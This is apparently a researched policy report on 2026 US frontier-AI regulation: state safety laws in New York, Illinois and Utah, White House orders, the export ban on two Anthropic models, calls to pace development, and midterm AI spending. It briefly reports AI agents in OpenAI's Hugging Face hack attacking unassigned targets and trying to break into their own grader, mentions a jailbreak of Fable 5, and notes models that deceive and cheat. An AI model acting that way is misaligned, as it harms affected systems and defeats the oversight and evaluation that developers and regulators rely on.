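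The amendment replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. It removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, limited most duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

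Trump's order probably had little to do with these changes. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry, and SB 53 gave Hochul a text that leading companies had already accepted. The administration disliked SB 53 too, so copying it was unlikely to satisfy it. Hochul also signed the amendment only a week after the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

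The changes mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The legislature's version would have been in force by then, because it would have taken effect in March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Like SB 1047, it would arguably have required OpenAI to report the hack. The final act's 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet California's narrower definition, and California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack under that definition.

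### New York's rules from January 2027

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2027. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

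The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. A developer that doesn't file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The filing requirement looks a little like licensing, since no large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but the act gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe.

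The office can write its own rules and may consider further reporting requirements. New York could therefore move away from California's approach without another vote in the legislature. Companies can reasonably worry about this, although the office had not yet imposed any such requirement when the amendment passed.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 and passed it two weeks later. Fifty-two senators and every voting member of the House supported it, while five Republican senators voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on 6 July, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

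The law largely copies California's and New York's but also requires an annual independent audit. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the version New York's legislature passed nor the final one requires an audit, though some accounts say New York did.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets three main conditions for auditors:

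- they must show they are competent, including by having employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models
- neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other
- the developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on what the audit finds

An accounting firm that hired safety researchers could qualify as an auditor, and so might a specialist research group. The state doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that when the bill first came up in committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from doing the audit. Legislators then added more detail about who could do it, and an auditor would now need a history of working with frontier safety experts.

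The developer must show the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

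These audits address the biggest weakness of SB 53, that nobody regularly checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. But a developer with a weak framework can still pass. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, says in Dougherty's article that a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous. The developer also chooses its auditor each year, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

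### Who supported and opposed the Illinois law

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and Anthropic requested some of the amendments. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies had taken opposite sides only weeks earlier on Illinois bills about liability for AI catastrophes. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It still preferred a federal law, but Congress hadn't passed one, and OpenAI now describes the three state laws as the basis for "a de facto national standard". Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply when NBC News asked them about the bill, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

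Opposition came mostly from trade groups. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, criticized the audits in committee.

NetChoice (2026) made the usual economic argument to legislators, that money spent on compliance couldn't be spent on better AI or safety research, and that investors and researchers would go to states with clearer rules. It didn't estimate what an audit would cost. If one cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. As with SB 1047, a developer couldn't avoid the cost just by moving to another state. NetChoice also objected to a ban on deploying models that posed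 an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the law Pritzker signed doesn't contain that ban.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argued that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers, but startups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit. He had a better point about the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used in the original training and in any later changes. A small company that modifies a large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer, with the same lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers.

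The strongest objection was that nobody yet knows how to do these audits. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA told Pritzker that AI auditors had no widely recognized standards or certifications. It preferred Virginia's approach of ordering a study of whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it.

The history of financial auditing is somewhat reassuring, because a legal requirement can give a profession a reason to develop standards. In the 1930s, Congress required independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, but American accountants didn't formally adopt "generally accepted auditing standards" until 1948. Accountants already had decades of experience by then, though, while frontier safety auditors have very little, so the first AI audits may well be poor. But Illinois gave companies almost 18 months to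 prepare, and the auditor's main task is to check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, which is narrower than certifying that a model is safe and seems feasible now.

### Do the three laws conflict?

The table compares the final Illinois and New York laws with SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
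|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Most duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Risk summary for each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
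| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

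No requirement in the table forces a company to break another state's law. One incident report sent to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline except the 24-hour one, which applies only if the danger to life is imminent. A company can also write one framework for all three states. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while the other two require only a description of how it "approaches" them, so a framework that satisfies New York should satisfy the others.

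The main extra cost is the Illinois audit. Filing fees and paperwork in New York and Illinois add a little more. A company that failed to report the same incident to all three states could also be fined by each of them, for a total of up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a second. These fines are still small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Keeping track of the rules is harder than following them. In July 2026 lawyers at Skadden, one of the country's largest law firms, summarized the Illinois law in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The summary still listed New York's old thresholds of $100 million in computing costs and 100 casualties, which legislators had dropped in March. If specialists can miss such a change, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some basis even when the laws are nearly identical.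 The laws could also diverge, because a California agency must recommend any updates to that state's definitions by January 2027 and officials in three states could interpret the same words differently.

Kudon complained that Illinois had broken the principle that all three states would follow the same framework. The audit does set Illinois apart, but a developer could use it everywhere as evidence that it follows its own framework. The cost would rise much faster if ten states each required a separate audit to a different standard. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so their rules will affect most leading developers even if no other state joins them.

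### Utah: a Republican bill and a one-sentence memo

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in Utah in early 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have protected whistleblowers and made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection and summaries of their risk assessments. The bill capped fines at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS. It resembled SB 53, but Fiefia put more emphasis on children. During the floor debate he described a teenager who, he said, had learned how to end his life from a chatbot that its developer had rushed out to beat a competitor.

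On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". In several conversations, officials had also urged Fiefia to drop the bill and told him that no changes would make it acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

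The memo didn't mention economic growth, China, conflicting state rules or broadband money. KUER (2026) reports that Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when asked. One possible concern is that published safety plans could reveal weaknesses to an adversary. California lets developers redact sensitive details for that reason, so this concern isn't an obvious reason to call a bill unfixable.

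The law firm Mintz (2026) contrasted the memo with Trump's executive order, which had listed child safety among the exceptions to the preemption he wanted from Congress. The White House could fairly reply that HB 286 also contained frontier safety provisions, which the exception didn't cover. But if officials had objected only to those provisions, they could have asked Fiefia to remove them.

The bill never received a final vote. House Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The White House's opposition is the most likely explanation, since the bill had just passed a committee unanimously, though legislators may have had other doubts about it. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, according to News From The States, which suggests that legislators were still interested in regulating AI.

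Utah's case is some of the best evidence that the administration can stop a state AI bill without suing, publishing a list of laws it considers bad or withholding a grant. It doesn't show that the executive order was responsible, because the White House could have sent the same memo without the order. Utah's Republican leaders also had political reasons to listen that Hochul and Pritzker did not.

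### Republican disagreement in the states

Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, who had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, said states should take the lead on AI rules, according to KUER. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise to Republican legislators not to use the order against child safety rules. Another, the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended the bill on conservative grounds, noting that it created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue.

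Florida shows a similar division. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who had run against Trump for president, proposed protections for children who use AI chatbots and limits on large data centers. When Trump announced his plan for an executive order that month, DeSantis replied that such an order could not preempt state legislation.

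## The White House and calls for restraint in 2026

The Trump administration opposed general safety rules for AI throughout 2026, but in June it set up a voluntary program for testing powerful models, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models. When the heads of leading AI companies asked in September for slower development and more oversight, Trump called the dangers they described a hoax.

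### The June executive order

Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it that day, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the US lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

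The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The part that concerns AI developers works as follows:

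- Officials write classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
- If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can prepare before others get the model.

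A developer can decline all of this without penalty. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An official later told CBS News that the administration had finished designing the program, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, while Trump's invites them to let the government run its own tests. Government testers with access to secret intelligence might well learn more than they would from a company's report. But the tests cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify a model for testing. The public also can't read classified results, whereas California requires large developers to publish a summary of the risks they assessed.

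### The ban on two Anthropic models

On 10 June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted rigorous testing of frontier models and said the government should block or reverse the release of any that didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 June, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

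Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 brought its abilities to the public with added safeguards. On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly separate Americans from everyone else, so it shut off both models for all customers.

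Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. By its account, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that a standard this strict would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every company.

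Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was reasonable. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but Anthropic's voluntary cooperation didn't protect it from a recall.

The two sides settled the matter privately. About two weeks after the ban, Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, writing that the two sides' work had "yielded significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. Around 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". He reserved the right to reconsider, Information Age reported.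 Fable was due to return the next day, after 19 days offline.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Powers over one company and rules for all

The Pentagon had its own dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills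 Kramer wrote in November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

Both episodes show that the administration was willing to interfere with a leading AI company at considerable cost to the company's business. In a September post, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, ABC News reports.

Security powers like these let officials act within hours, while a legislature would need months to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak. Officials can also rely on intelligence that would be dangerous to publish. But a company can't prepare for an unwritten standard, and its rivals can't learn from a decision whose reasons are secret. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Officials can also apply these powers to a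 single company, which makes it easy to target one they dislike.

A general rule like SB 53 applies to every developer above a threshold, whether the company supports the president or criticizes him, and developers can read it in advance. But a threshold or a list of duties can miss a new kind of danger, as California's definition of an incident arguably did in July.

The two kinds of power can also work together. After June, developers had a reason outside the order to join the voluntary testing program, because officials had shown what they could do to a released model. Trump's promise not to create a licensing system covered only the powers in that part of his order, so it didn't rule out another export ban.

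Anthropic said in its June statement that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Opponents of oversight who worry about the economy also have good reason to want such a process. A company can plan a launch around a 30-day review, but a sudden recall leaves it no time to prepare and cuts off every user, including customers who have built products on the model.

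### The warnings before Amodei's essay

The September dispute began among employees of the AI companies. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 of them signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace AI development. In the second week of September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. An Anthropic employee also quit over safety that week, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

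On Thursday, 10 September, as he left the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, Trump dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction. Altman had met him on the sidelines of the convention that week.

### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei acknowledged that the hack did little damage, but he worried about a later swarm of agents with the same faulty goals and much greater abilities.

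The second reason is better documented than the first, because outside researchers investigated the hack, while the companies hold much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving itself. But the worry doesn't depend on the exact speed. If developers keep finding serious faults only after a model has misbehaved, those faults will do more harm as models become more capable.

Amodei did not support calls for a pause in 2023. He thought models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well. He believes even another year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical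 progress.

He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
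3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of others. Amodei pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 and didn't make it fix them in time. Those supervisors had legal power over the bank, whereas a private evaluator working at Anthropic by invitation could report a problem but couldn't order the company to stop.

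Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for government help with international coordination. Musk also agreed. The three men ran the companies that build most American frontier models.

### Could the United States pace itself and keep its lead?

Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead. This depends heavily on the third step. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of ability in 12 months, and Chinese companies would reach it six to nine months later, in line with Sacks's estimate of the lead. If the American companies take an extra year and nothing else changes, the Chinese companies would get there first, after 18 to 21 months rather than 24.

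This example probably makes China look somewhat faster than it would be, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Stricter chip exports could slow them further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says the United States should seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". But the objection about China is stronger against a pause of a year or two than against the four-week reviews that Sacks and others also criticize. Someone could reasonably support the first step, which needn't delay a model, and reject a long slowdown that China didn't join.

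### Trump's replies

Reporters asked Trump about the essay on Sunday, 13 September, at his resort in Ireland. He repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Asked later whether he was minimizing the risks, he said, "I'm not downplaying," and predicted that AI would do far more good than harm.

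House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but didn't want to lose ground to China. He suggested gathering the industry's leaders in one room. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to help slow AI development and criticized Republican leaders for sending members home for the rest of the month. Neither proposed specific rules that day.

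Trump was much harsher in a series of posts on Monday, calling the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

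The claim about a strong president had some merit, since Trump's officials had taken two models off the market in a single evening in June. But a president can act only on dangers he knows about, and under current law he mostly depends on companies to tell him. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI disclosed it, and California officials said even their state's safety law hadn't required a report.

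Trump's argument about China also didn't answer Amodei's main point. If a swarm of agents could seize control of much of the internet, American companies would suffer whether or not the United States was ahead. Trump could have argued that such a disaster was very unlikely, or that American leadership would make it easier to prevent. He made a version of the second argument on Sunday, when he said that winning would help to deal with the risks, but by Monday he was calling the risks a hoax.

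### Were the warnings self-serving?

Trump's allies argued that the fear was manufactured. Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu reports that shortly before the essay, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. The July letter and the public resignation make this hard to believe as a full explanation, though a campaign could still amplify a worry that thousands of people sincerely hold.

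The more serious charge is that Anthropic would profit from the rules it wanted. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests would especially hurt open-source developers. The article compares the proposal to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market.

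Critics who favor regulation were also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to go public. Because he objects to letting the industry police itself, he favors stronger government rules, whereas Sacks favors weaker ones.

Anthropic could gain from a slowdown. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead and could spend less on chips. Amodei had answered such criticism in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). He said the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

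It seems right to consider the proposals one by one. Embedded evaluators would burden the largest companies but not small startups, unless the rule also covered them. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would let smaller rivals catch up. The charge of self-interest is strongest against a power to block releases, because regulators might be stricter with open models, which developers can't recall. Stricter treatment would have a safety justification, but it would also benefit Anthropic, which sells access to models it hosts.

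Altman and Musk complicate this account because both compete with Anthropic and had no obvious reason to help it stay ahead, though a company that is behind might welcome a chance to catch up. Trump's argument also conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that would bankrupt them, whereas Sacks thought such rules would protect them from competition. Strict rules could hurt the leaders and hurt smaller companies even more, but the leaders would have little reason to lobby for rules that would bankrupt them.

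Anthropic's draft prospectus, which leaked later in September, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is not strong evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of there to protect themselves from lawsuits. In any case, a person's motives don't determine whether the danger is real, and the Hugging Face hack happened at a company that competes with Amodei's.

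### Could rivals legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law makes Amodei's second step difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Anthropic can decide on its own to delay a model for two months without breaking antitrust law, but if it agrees with OpenAI that both will delay, a court could see two rivals agreeing to withhold better products from their customers.

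A good safety reason might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to limit the pace of development. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court replied that Congress had chosen competition and that courts could not accept an argument that competition itself was unreasonable. A joint limit on the pace of AI development looks much more like the kind of agreement the law forbids than an agreement on shared tests or security practices does. Companies that agreed only on such standards would be in a stronger position, because courts usually weigh the benefits of standards against any harm to competition.

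Stanciuc reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. A president can't grant full immunity, because states and private customers can bring antitrust cases even if he has the Justice Department promise not to sue. The Defense Production Act offers a partial solution. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives companies a legal defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An AI agreement would need the administration's support, but in September the president was calling the problem a hoax.

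On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed with one another, and several executives endorsing the same idea doesn't prove that. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment is somewhat harder for the companies to defend, but that commitment was to let in evaluators and didn't limit output.

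The suit looks weak, but it shows why a company's lawyers might advise against even discussing a joint slowdown. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could cover the easier cases, such as sharing information about dangerous incidents.

### The accord of 29 September

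Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also calls for protection against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

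Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei called the accord "a start".

With the accord, Trump publicly accepted that outsiders should check what frontier companies do, which moved him closer to Amodei's first step than his posts two weeks earlier had suggested. But companies can ignore a moral duty when it becomes expensive, and nobody can fine them for doing so. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If accurate, the report is a good reason to doubt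 that self-policing is enough.

California's SB 53 could give the accord some force. It would bind a company to any of these promises that the company wrote into its published safety framework, so a cautious company might leave them out.

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", a change that didn't affect any company's duties.

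### From October to the Shenzhen summit

The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September included a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't slow either country's development, so it is only a small part of his third step.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In September, Trump had talked of creating a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Putting an intelligence official in charge of the task force suggests that Trump saw AI risk mainly as a security matter. A task force can coordinate agencies and recommend policies, but it has no more power over developers than existing laws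 give those agencies.

Trump sounded more open to regulation after the November elections. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He worried that rules could push the country into "a deep second position" and incorrectly claimed that China had no rules of its own. China requires security assessments for many public AI services. His worry could still be valid, because those assessments do little to slow the training of new models.

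On 19 November he told foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Bloomberg, in a story published by Business Standard, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation".

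The difference matters because a president who opposes "robust" regulation would presumably veto a strong safety law from Congress, while one who opposes "globalist" regulation might sign that law and refuse only to let an international body enforce it. "Globalist" is plausible because the president was addressing foreign governments, but only a recording or an official transcript could settle which word he used. Both versions continue with "or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence, so he opposes a great deal of regulation even on the milder reading.

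### Did the policy change?

Trump's language shifted from "hoax" to "guardrails" in eight weeks, while developers' legal duties barely moved.

| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | Who had a legal duty to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered a program for testing models | No developer |
| 12 June | Banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| September | Agreed to an incident hotline with China | No developer |
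| 29 September | Signed the accord with AI companies | No developer |
| 4 October | Announced the Super Intelligence Force | No developer |
| November | Restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | Chip suppliers and data centers |

Policy changed most in June, before Amodei's September essay. Until then, the administration had mostly worked to remove federal rules and discourage state ones. Afterward, it had a way to test dangerous models and had shown that it would pull one from the market. The September warnings may have led to the accord 17 days later, but the accord still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

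A general duty for developers would be a real change. Amodei outlined one with five elements in his November essay: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and said it had taken first steps toward the rest. Trump could accept the first three without slowing any American company much, and they are close to what he had already asked companies to do voluntarily. The last two, which limit the speed of development, would directly contradict what he said about China all year.

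## The 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the Congress that will decide whether to write federal AI rules and whether to override state ones. AI investors, company executives and groups worried about AI safety all spent heavily to influence the races. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, but it is hard to tell how much AI money affected the results.

### Who paid for the campaigns

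A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't give them money or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take what critics call "dark money" from nonprofits that keep their own donors secret. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

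The best-known network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*. The network's backers argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

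Public First, the main network on the other side, wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend these donations on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit could pay its other bills with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other funds on campaigns. Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave their own money to Public First's super PACs.

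Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly tried to defeat candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance has received money from AI company employees and from teachers' and professors' unions. Gage calls these groups "populist" because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

The groups that favored stricter rules spent more on federal races than the industry's allies did, $44.4 million against $27.9 million by 6 November, by Gage's count. Stan reports that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

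Neither total covers state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes heavy spending there by both sides. Meta concentrated on these races, and early in 2026 it planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs on state candidates friendly to the AI industry. This money could matter more than the money spent on congressional races, because the states have written nearly all the binding rules for frontier developers so far.

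### The Bores primary

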